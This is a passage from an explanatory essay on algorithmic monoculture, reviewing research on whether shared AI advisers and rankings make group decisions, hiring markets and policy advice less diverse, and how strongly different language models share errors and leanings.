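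Each shareholder is acting sensibly. A single vote matters only when the others are tied, and a shareholder who expects to break a tie between people who follow the adviser and people who vote at random should use the more accurate source, even if the difference is tiny. But independent research also benefits everyone because its mistakes are separate from the adviser's, and no shareholder has enough reason to pay for that shared benefit.

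Malenko and Malenko conclude that the adviser improves the vote only if its recommendations are accurate enough. In the example, free advice has to be right more than 79% of the time. If nobody would have done any research anyway, the advice can only help, because it doesn't replace any research. They also find that lowering the adviser's fees can make votes worse when its information is poor, because more shareholders then give up their own research. This is a concern for chatbots because they cost very little to use.

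Shared advice can leave the group better off if people receive it before deciding whether to do their own research. Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026), in *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*, assume this order, and also that a company's board knows at least as much as any single shareholder. Without an adviser, shareholders would approve whatever the board proposed. With one, they can use disagreements between the board and the adviser to identify proposals worth investigating, and some of them do so. The benefit is greatest when the board and the adviser are about equally well informed. It requires enough time for research after the advice arrives and two sources that can disagree. If the board had drafted its proposal with the same chatbot that the shareholders later consulted, there would be fewer disagreements to prompt research.

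### The case that monoculture is mostly harmless

Hedden and Raghavan give the fullest defence of shared algorithms, though Raghavan also co-wrote the paper that started the theoretical worry about them. They begin with the most common objection, which they attribute mainly to Kathleen Creel and her co-authors: if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it scores badly is shut out everywhere.

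They reply that employers still have jobs to fill. The runner-up for one job may be the top remaining candidate for the next, and if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one. Under polyculture, with 100 candidates and 90 firms filling one job each, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can also end up jobless if each firm hires a different first choice. This counts against an argument critics may make, that polyculture is less likely to shut out a group because excluding ten people would take 90 biased algorithms instead of the one needed under monoculture.

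Whether monoculture or polyculture is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture is certain not to exclude a group, but polyculture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either case is more realistic.

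They also doubt that monoculture locks the same people out year after year. A decent algorithm updates its ranking to reflect recent work and new qualifications. Applicants may find a single algorithm easier to game because there is only one target, but under polyculture they can still pick one firm and game its algorithm.

They also argue that polyculture improves accuracy less than the two hiring models suggest, because algorithms that train on overlapping data tend to make overlapping mistakes, just as hiring managers do. They add that firms can leave a monoculture. If every competitor relies on one ranking, a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the ranking overlooks.

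### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) turns this last argument into a guarantee. If each firm picks whichever private or shared ranking serves it best, the total value of the people the firms hire is at least half of what the best possible assignment of rankings to firms would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and rankings. (Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the two-firm paper, is a different person.)

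The proof compares the actual outcome with the best assignment, candidate by candidate. When a firm's turn comes in the actual outcome, each person it would hire under the best assignment is either still available or already working for another firm. If the people already hired account for at least half the best total, the actual outcome includes at least that half. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could then expect to get at least its share of that value by switching to the ranking it would use under the best assignment. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least half the best total.

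Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved. In their near-worst case, one ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another lists the best candidate and an almost equally good one near the top. Every firm chooses the first ranking. One firm hires the best candidate, and the others in effect pick at random from an enormous pool, so they almost always miss the second good candidate and hire people of no value.

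Hedden and Raghavan take the bound as evidence that monoculture can do only modest harm when firms choose freely. But a guarantee of half still allows a loss of 40% of the value of all hires, which would be a disaster. The small losses in the worked examples are more reassuring, but those examples use tiny markets and simple error patterns. The guarantee also requires every ranking to be more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely, as it might be for a group that a model consistently underrates, the guarantee falls from half to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

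### Combining many judgments into one

A shared algorithm can use information from more than one evaluator. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a monoculture could simulate the whole polyculture and copy its results, so in principle it never has to do worse. It can do better by averaging the separate estimates, because each firm in a polyculture decides using only its own estimate, which wastes the information in the others.

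In their hiring simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms hired in turn in one version and all at once in another, with ten jobs each. The order of the methods was the same in both versions, with the ensemble best and the ordinary shared ranking worst.

The set-up favored the separate estimates over the ordinary shared ranking, because the separate estimates had fully independent errors and the shared ranking was no more accurate than any one firm's. People usually adopt a shared tool because they think it is better than their own judgment, and the simulations don't cover that case.

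An ensemble of models also needs members that fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that retraining with fresh randomness can help when the mistakes come from chance in the training process. Under certain conditions, the probability that all the models fail together then falls exponentially with the number of models. But if the data contain nobody from some small group of well-qualified people, every model may reject those people however often the developer retrains, and only more data helps. An ensemble of chatbots trained on much the same text would have the same weakness for whatever that text leaves out.

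### Options that nobody tries again

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of exploration more seriously than the other objections. When everyone learns from the same information, people may stop trying options that only looked bad at first. To test this, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same few results for each option and picks whichever has the better record so far. Under monoculture, each person sees the results of everyone before them. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an observer with access to all the results checks which option has done better.

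The observer was wrong more often under monoculture, and adding more separate groups reduced the failures. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people abandon it and get no new results that could correct their impression. With a single shared record, this mistake can become permanent. Several groups mislead the observer only if they all make the same mistake. Suppose that, given the starting results, each group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. The chance that three groups all do so is only 0.8%. Hedden and Raghavan proved that monoculture always fails more often in this model if the process runs for long enough.

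This result is about what an observer can learn. It doesn't mean people are better off in the meantime, because a group that has settled on the worse option keeps choosing it until someone shows it the other groups' results.

Hiring forces firms to explore to some extent, since they can't all employ the same person. In a second simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture still produced better hires than ordinary monoculture, and it left an observer better able to pick out the best candidates afterwards. Pooling all the firms' starting information produced the best hires and left the observer about as well informed as polyculture did.

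Several things weaken the objection in practice. Large platforms deliberately show some users results that look second-best to test whether they are better than expected. People also differ in their tastes, and some ignore recommendations. According to Hedden and Raghavan, even a small amount of this variation can produce enough exploration for everyone.

### From rankings to advice

Once one firm hires a candidate, no other firm can, but most advice isn't used up when someone follows it. The problem in the two-firm example therefore applies to advice only when the people advised are competing for the same thing, as the coffee chains were.

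Hedden and Raghavan's defence is somewhat weaker for the same reason. A fixed number of jobs keeps the number of excluded people constant and pushes firms towards candidates they would otherwise overlook. No similar limit stops every doctor in a country from prescribing the same drug and leaving a better one untried. Hedden and Raghavan accept that awards juries, who can all honour the same actor, would exclude more people if they shared a ranking. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

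The exploration model also assumes that the shared source learns from each result as it comes in. A chatbot usually receives no data on how a patient did, and it changes only when the company updates it. It could keep recommending the weaker drug for longer than the people in the simulation would, while doctors produced less and less evidence about the alternative. But a chatbot that recommends one drug in 70 answers out of 100 and another in the other 30 keeps both in use.

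Being free to reject advice helps less than one might expect. Kleinberg and colleagues let firms hire any remaining candidate and found that following the ranking was still the best policy if firms had no other way to tell candidates apart. Treasurers have other information, because they know their own cities. People can also respond to others getting the same advice. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that firms sharing a ranking can do much better overall if they use it strategically instead of just pursuing the top candidates. But a firm has to know that its rivals have the same list, and the treasurers don't know that the others are getting the same advice.

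The guarantee of half the best outcome is also harder to rely on when firms use models for advice. It depends on firms knowing, or learning from experience, which source serves them best. A treasurer who makes one large borrowing decision a year, and never sees what would have happened otherwise, has little chance to learn whether a second source would have been worth consulting.

Malenko and Malenko's result applies best to AI advice, because the shareholders in their model can ignore the advice and all want the same outcome. It covers decisions that people make together, such as a board's vote or a committee's forecast. A doctor who treats one patient and skips an hour of reading because a better source is available usually does that patient no harm. The group loses something only if the doctor would have shared what the reading taught them.

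## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Dividing the hundred treasurers among several chatbots protects them only if the chatbots make different mistakes. Researchers have compared models' mistakes on exam questions, job applications and forecasts. They usually report more agreement than they would expect by chance, though they disagree about how much agreement chance would produce.

### The same wrong answers

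The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. One had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had those of 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

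On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give about 13%, since most questions had ten options. On the second leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among three wrong options. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

Two models from the same company agreed only modestly more often than other pairs, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 points on the second. Accuracy made a bigger difference on the second leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging even when they look different. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer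 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between the models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairings in all. The researchers rated 450 of these pairings by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65.

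### How much agreement to expect

The chance rates for the exam questions assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but many questions have one wrong option that looks right. Suppose that models that get a question wrong choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. If two models both get the question wrong and choose independently, they will pick the same wrong option 54% of the time, compared with 33% if the options were equally tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

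Differences in question difficulty can also make independent models look correlated. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models are each right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. Even if their mistakes are otherwise independent, both will be wrong on about 25% of the questions, compared with the 14% you would expect from their overall accuracy alone.

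Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to each answer option separately, so it also accounted for tempting wrong answers. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The correlations were also well below those from the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Under that measure, which also does not account for difficulty, more capable models had made more similar mistakes.

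This does not prove that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. If every model in a comparison fails a question, the method attributes the failures to the question's difficulty rather than to correlation between the models. The correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

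Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on the smaller leaderboard err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or are too alike for the method to detect what they share. The larger leaderboard has a wider variety of models, which formed two clusters. These clusters matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects the models were good at, which the researchers take as evidence of some real monoculture.

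*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates chance agreement differently. The study gave 38 models ten sets of test questions and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs typically scored about 0.14. That score may be too high, because the baseline doesn't fully allow for both models failing on the hardest questions. But the baseline also counts any mistake that nearly all the models make as chance, and switching chatbots cannot fix those mistakes.

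Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which pairs of models would make the same mistakes. They measured how much two models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions had in common by compressing them, as a zip program would. Texts with similar patterns compress better together than separately. After correcting this measure for the characters used, they found that the most similar pairs scored 0.17 for shared mistakes and the least similar scored 0.09. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

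The most useful comparison for advice is with the people who would otherwise have answered, because a mistake that all the chatbots share leaves the treasurers' association worse off only if the treasurers' own mistakes would have been more varied. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for judgments of which sentences in a text matter most, measuring agreement between models on a scale set by human disagreement. As Jo and colleagues point out, someone still has to choose the people, and a hundred treasurers may agree with each other more than a hundred randomly chosen adults would.

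### Forecasts of the same events

Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models, which seems to show that they share nearly all their errors. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average.

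But both errors in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who know nothing about the questions and always say 50% will both be 0.5 too low when the answer is yes and 0.5 too high when it is no, so their errors will correlate perfectly.

Forecasters who pick numbers at random do almost as well on this measure as Spiro's models. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two people each answer every question with their own random number between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's numbers have a variance of about 0.083. Only the outcome is common to both errors, so their correlation is

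0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared bias. The résumé test by Kim and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem, because they subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores. If the person rating a résumé was unusually harsh, both models would seem to have overrated it.

A better analysis would separate the questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. Within each group the outcome is constant, so any correlation must come from the forecasts, and the two people picking random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. Some of the remaining correlation would still reflect good shared information, such as knowing that incumbents often win elections. To distinguish this from shared bias, Spiro would need individual people to forecast the same questions with the same information, and then check whether pairs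 of models correlate more than pairs of people. Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

A simpler result in the same study is better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the questions were independent, luck in how they resolved would typically account for only about 2 points. The cause may be caution, since a forecaster who knows little and stays near 50% will overestimate yes on average whenever most questions resolve no. But a user who switched between these three models would still have got forecasts that were too high on average.

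### Newer models

Spiro and Kim and colleagues mostly tested models that have since been retired or replaced. In the most recent direct test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs of answers, the three models chose the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. This measure avoids the flaw in Spiro's, because two judges who guessed at random would have uncorrelated errors.

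Five smaller models that anyone can download were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at just 0.20. Among the strongest models, using different companies' models didn't reduce the correlation. In a group of six that included three versions of Gemini, errors correlated at an average of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the results, but Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how the small models did, and different questions may be hard for large models.

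Mistakes in the reference answers could account for much of the correlation. Suppose 4% of the references are wrong, and two strong models each independently make a real mistake on 4% of the pairs. Each model will appear to be wrong on nearly 8% of the pairs, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46, because both will disagree with the same bad references. A strong model's apparent errors would correlate with a small model's at only about 0.1, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues found. They tested the effect of faulty references by flipping up to 10% of them, and the correlation barely changed, but they ran this test on the small models, which were wrong so often that a few more bad references made little difference.

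If the 0.56 figure is taken at face value, the treasurers would still benefit somewhat from using different chatbots. If their three chatbots' errors correlated at 0.56 instead of the 0.8 assumed earlier, dividing the treasurers among them would reduce the error of the group average from 2.5 to about 2.2. With three independent chatbots, it would fall to 1.5.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as expected if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted the joint failures of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics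 problems, or about 5%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 problems could have errors in the answer key, and the models may have given different wrong answers.

On graduate-level science questions, Chen found that joint failure was more common when models had to write out an answer, where it reached 12.7%, than when they could choose from a list. With a list, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. People asking for advice rarely supply a list that contains the right answer, so multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often every available chatbot would give them a wrong answer.

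It is unclear whether models are becoming more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared open-ended answers from five families of models released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures that ranged from vocabulary to the use of lists. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures where their similarity changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 where theirs did.

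Different models' answers did become more similar in overall meaning, which matters more for advice than whether they use bullet points. But the standard measure of overall meaning is crude. It had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, compared with 0.61 for a sentence-by-sentence comparison. Qiu and colleagues found that differences in detailed content remained or grew. These findings don't show whether the answers contained the same mistakes.

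### Job applicants and rivals

Kim and colleagues used their models' résumé ratings to simulate how these correlations would affect a labour market. In one version, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. When all firms used the same model, three-quarters of applicants got no interviews. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If the 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of this exclusion may be deserved, as Kim and colleagues note, since 20 careful human recruiters would also all reject an applicant who was clearly unsuited to the job.

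In another version, each firm could hire only one person, and firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best when each used one of the newest models. These were more correlated with each other than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get an employer they preferred when all firms used one model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used one model, and raised it about sevenfold when firms ranked applicants at random.

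Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found less exclusion than Kim and colleagues did. They tested for monoculture and for the opposite problem, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's result depends on which model assesses them. They ran 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and the results fell between the two extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how selective the decisions are. When each firm interviews only a quarter of the applicants, some people will get no interviews even if the firms use fairly different models.

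Changing the prompt also varied a single model's predictions to some extent. Treasurers who use the same chatbot but describe their cities in their own words may therefore get somewhat less uniform advice than tests with a fixed prompt suggest.

Models also stay fairly alike when their instructions tell them to differ. Ballestero and colleagues, whose naming experiment showed this for copies of one model, also paired different models and included a task in which any valid answer would do. The people could win a dollar, whereas the models only read that they would receive a reward. The table shows how often two answers matched:

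| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Using two different models instead of two copies of one removes, on average, about two-thirds of the unwanted matches, but still leaves more than twice as many as between people. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11%. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better at differing, as did models told to write a long list of options first and then pick one at random. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, partly from models that were already old, such as GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

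### Why models resemble one another

Researchers usually suggest three causes of shared mistakes: common components, similar training on human feedback, and overlapping training text. High accuracy may be a fourth. Two very good models both get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes come from the same small set of tricky or wrongly marked questions.

The evidence on shared components is mixed, but they seem to make models' mistakes more similar without making them identical. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture agreed on their mistakes about 8 points more often than other pairs. This is only an association, and companies don't always disclose what their models are built from. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares two models, Llama and Hermes, that share the same base weights (the numbers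 a model learns in its first and longest stage of training) and differ only in their later training. Their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at just 0.05, while Llama's correlated at almost 0.6 with those of models from three other companies. But Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of the questions, so its results are very noisy. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed. The copies' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

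Companies train chatbots on example answers and on ratings of which answers are better, which might teach different models the same habits. Goel and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the stage that uses example answers, strengthened the link between capability and similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested the ratings stage more directly. They trained three small models with one ratings-based method and found that the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence that such training isn't enough on its own to make models' mistakes more alike, at least in small models, but large companies train their models far more heavily.

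Overlapping training text is the most popular explanation for shared mistakes, but it is also the hardest to test because every major model learns from much of the same internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four companies made similar errors about the features of 300 writing systems. It attributes this to shared web text, since the models' training differs in most other ways. The inference is reasonable, but the study did not include a model trained on different text for comparison.

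In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it on about a thousand example answers. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics that the examples had not covered. For four of the topics, including time and doubt, the model strongly preferred one image, a preference it could not have learned from the examples.

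Fortier and colleagues next tried to change the favourites by adding one new example for each topic. An example that used the model's existing favourite made it much more common, raising it to between 48% and 92% of the answers. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept calling time a river. The model began to use the sandwich comparison only after they repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that the later training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences that the model already has from its original text. How often an image appeared in that text did not predict the favourites by itself.

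If the same is true of errors, companies could not remove them just by collecting more varied feedback. But Fortier and colleagues studied why one model keeps giving the same answer, not why two companies' models make the same mistake. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes, which none of these studies did.

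## Whether models lean the same way on policy and business questions

Many of the treasurers' questions, such as whether a careful city should borrow now or wait, can't be tested with an answer key. Researchers who study this kind of advice therefore look for shared leanings instead of shared errors. They put the same dilemma to several models many times, change some of the details, and see whether the answers change. Agreement alone proves little, since sensible advisers often agree. There is more reason to suspect a shared leaning when models give the same answer even though the circumstances call for a different one, or change their answer when nothing relevant has changed.

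### Seven business choices

In March 2026, the management researchers Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina reported how seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, answered seven common strategy questions. Each question had two options, such as competing on low prices or offering something distinctive. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times. They then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts and more than 15,000 with different descriptions of the company.

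On most questions, the models nearly always chose the same side. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary from the University of Duisburg-Essen, reports that they told companies to stand out instead of competing on cost, and to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. They also recommended long-term plans even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. ChatGPT tended to favour exploring, while other models leaned towards exploiting.

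The models' preferences often survived when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons first (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). Describing the company in detail helped only modestly, by about 11% according to the newsletter The Weekly AI Marketing Brief. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina compares the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular.

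Giving a start-up and a conglomerate the same advice is not necessarily a mistake. Both may do better by offering something distinctive, and the researchers had no record of which option would have worked better. The result is most worrying for companies whose circumstances clearly favour the unfashionable option, such as one about to run out of cash. The comparison with human consultants also matters, because they read many of the same management books.

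The researchers think the models respond to the connotations of words. In business writing, "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds like failure. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues more generally that models put into words the average of what they have read. If connotations are the cause, describing the options in plain terms, such as "charge less than every rival", should weaken the preference.

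### How a forced choice differs from a consultation

Few executives ask a chatbot to pick one of two words. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended doing both, such as offering a distinctive product and the lowest price. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this a trap because hybrid strategies leave a company's priorities unclear. Every company still gets the same answer, but advice to do both leaves the real decision to each executive, and executives will decide differently.

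The order of the options can also distort a forced choice. Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* describes 48,316 usable trials in which 42 models chose between two meaningless labels. The choices depended partly on which label came first and how it was worded. If a researcher always lists the same option first, several models with the same order bias will seem to share an opinion about strategy. The bias would align real users' decisions less, because users list the options in different orders. One treasurer might write "borrow or wait" and another "wait or borrow".

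A forced choice also skips the step where someone decides what the options are. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomised trial of 305 MBA students in which some had a model's help to define the problem and to suggest and judge solutions. This help increased the number of options they came up with. A model that helps define the problem can influence which options an executive considers, and a test with two fixed options cannot detect this. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* makes a similar point about officials who ask a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area, because the summary includes some things and leaves others out.

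Models also give similar answers to open questions, so the question format cannot explain all the agreement. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a study in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. *Man's Search for Meaning* was the answer 73% of the time when the question was which book would change the user's life. Computer science made up 90% of the answers about what to study. Among answers about where to put $10,000 that named any option, 98% named an index fund. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer.

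This is one person's experiment, although an independent recount of the data found the same pattern. The agreement also means something different for each of the three questions. Many careful human advisers would suggest an index fund to a stranger with $10,000, and the advice does not get worse when more small savers follow it. Computer science may be a good choice for one student but a worse one if most students make it, like the best neighbourhood in the coffee-chain example. No single book is likely to change the lives of nearly three-quarters of readers, so that much agreement on one book probably does not reflect readers' experience.

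Giving the model specific information about the user's situation, or a random number to choose with, did change the answers in Collier's experiment. Company details had a much smaller effect in the strategy study, possibly because details can rule out many answers to an open question but rarely rule out "think long term". If so, the treasurers would get more varied advice if they attached their budgets and asked what to do than if they asked whether cities should generally be cautious about debt.

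### Existing plans and new plans

*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*, provides the clearest evidence that models share a leaning on policy. Its experiment described the same trade-off in two ways. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example. In one version, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

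Wynes and colleagues built 24 such scenarios from four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality), three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario twice at every whole-number cost from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 answers. Another model classified each answer as going ahead, backing out or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

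On average, the chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Headlines have used a more dramatic figure. DeWeerdt (2026) writes in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. ScholarPeer explains that 7.5 is an odds ratio and that the rate of going ahead only doubled. The two percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The researchers' higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario.

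Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers. That figure would also be low if every chatbot had answered at random, so it shows a shared leaning only in combination with the large gap between 70% and 34%. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same gap, which suggests that it is not limited to older systems. However, all the answers come from variations on four topics, so the evidence is narrower than the number of answers makes it look.

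A tendency to say no could explain part of the result. In the wind turbine example, answering no to both questions means rejecting the new pause and keeping the existing one. Models do seem to have this tendency. In an experiment on moral dilemmas described by PsyPost, they leaned towards "no" even when researchers reworded the question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. They were also more likely than people to endorse doing nothing. This difference matters because people have a status quo bias too, and shared advice adds to it only if the models' bias is stronger or affects different decisions.

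Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the bias when they asked the chatbots for recipes or home heating advice. For cars, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric vehicle to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, though in both countries less often than people were already buying them, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

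### What a preference for the status quo does to many decisions

A shared preference for the status quo pushes each city towards the policy it already has, so cities with different policies are pushed in different directions. Suppose 100 cities ask a chatbot whether to have a road levy, and it recommends the levy at the rates Wynes and colleagues found. If no city has the levy, the chatbot recommends introducing it to 34. If every city has it, the chatbot recommends keeping it to 70. If half have it, the chatbot tells 35 of those 50 to keep it and 17 of the other 50 to introduce it, so it recommends the levy to 52 cities in total.

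A chatbot that ignores each city's current policy and favours the levy 52% of the time would also recommend it to 52 cities, the same number as the biased chatbot in the last case. But it would tell 50 cities to change their policy, while the biased chatbot would tell only 32. When cities start from different positions, the bias therefore mostly preserves their differences and slows change in both directions. It shifts the total number of recommendations for the levy only if most cities start from the same position.

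This worries Wynes in climate policy, because most places start with high emissions. He also suggests that favouring the status quo may be good elsewhere, as with proven medical treatments. For the treasurers, the effect depends on what counts as the existing plan. A model may advise a city that borrows for roads every year to continue, and a city that has never borrowed to wait.

### Political attitudes and policy advice

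A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to its advice. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) put questionnaires about the environment to 31 models, which often gave progressive answers. These answers did not vary systematically with a model's size, origin or release. In policy dilemmas, however, Wynes and colleagues found that chatbots favoured whatever was already in place, even when it was bad for the climate.

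The models in *Greener Than Humans?* also changed their answers to match the user's stated political position. Many real users reveal their politics in how they write, so they might not encounter the leaning measured by a questionnaire that gives the model no information about the user.

At least one large test has covered foreign policy. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that models' recommendations were biased. CSIS believes careful instructions and further training could reduce these biases. The test dates from around the launch of ChatGPT Gov, a version for US government agencies, and companies have since replaced the models it covered. It is also weaker evidence than the Waterloo result that models lean the same way, because each model may be biased in a different direction. Neither test shows how current models lean on taxes,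 public borrowing or interest rates.

### Optimistic forecasts

Stock forecasts are closer to the treasurers' financial questions. They can eventually be checked, so a consistent tilt is strictly a shared error, but an investor can't recognise it when asking for advice. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked for the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while actual returns averaged 1.12%. Compounded over a year, those rates are about 27% and 14%.

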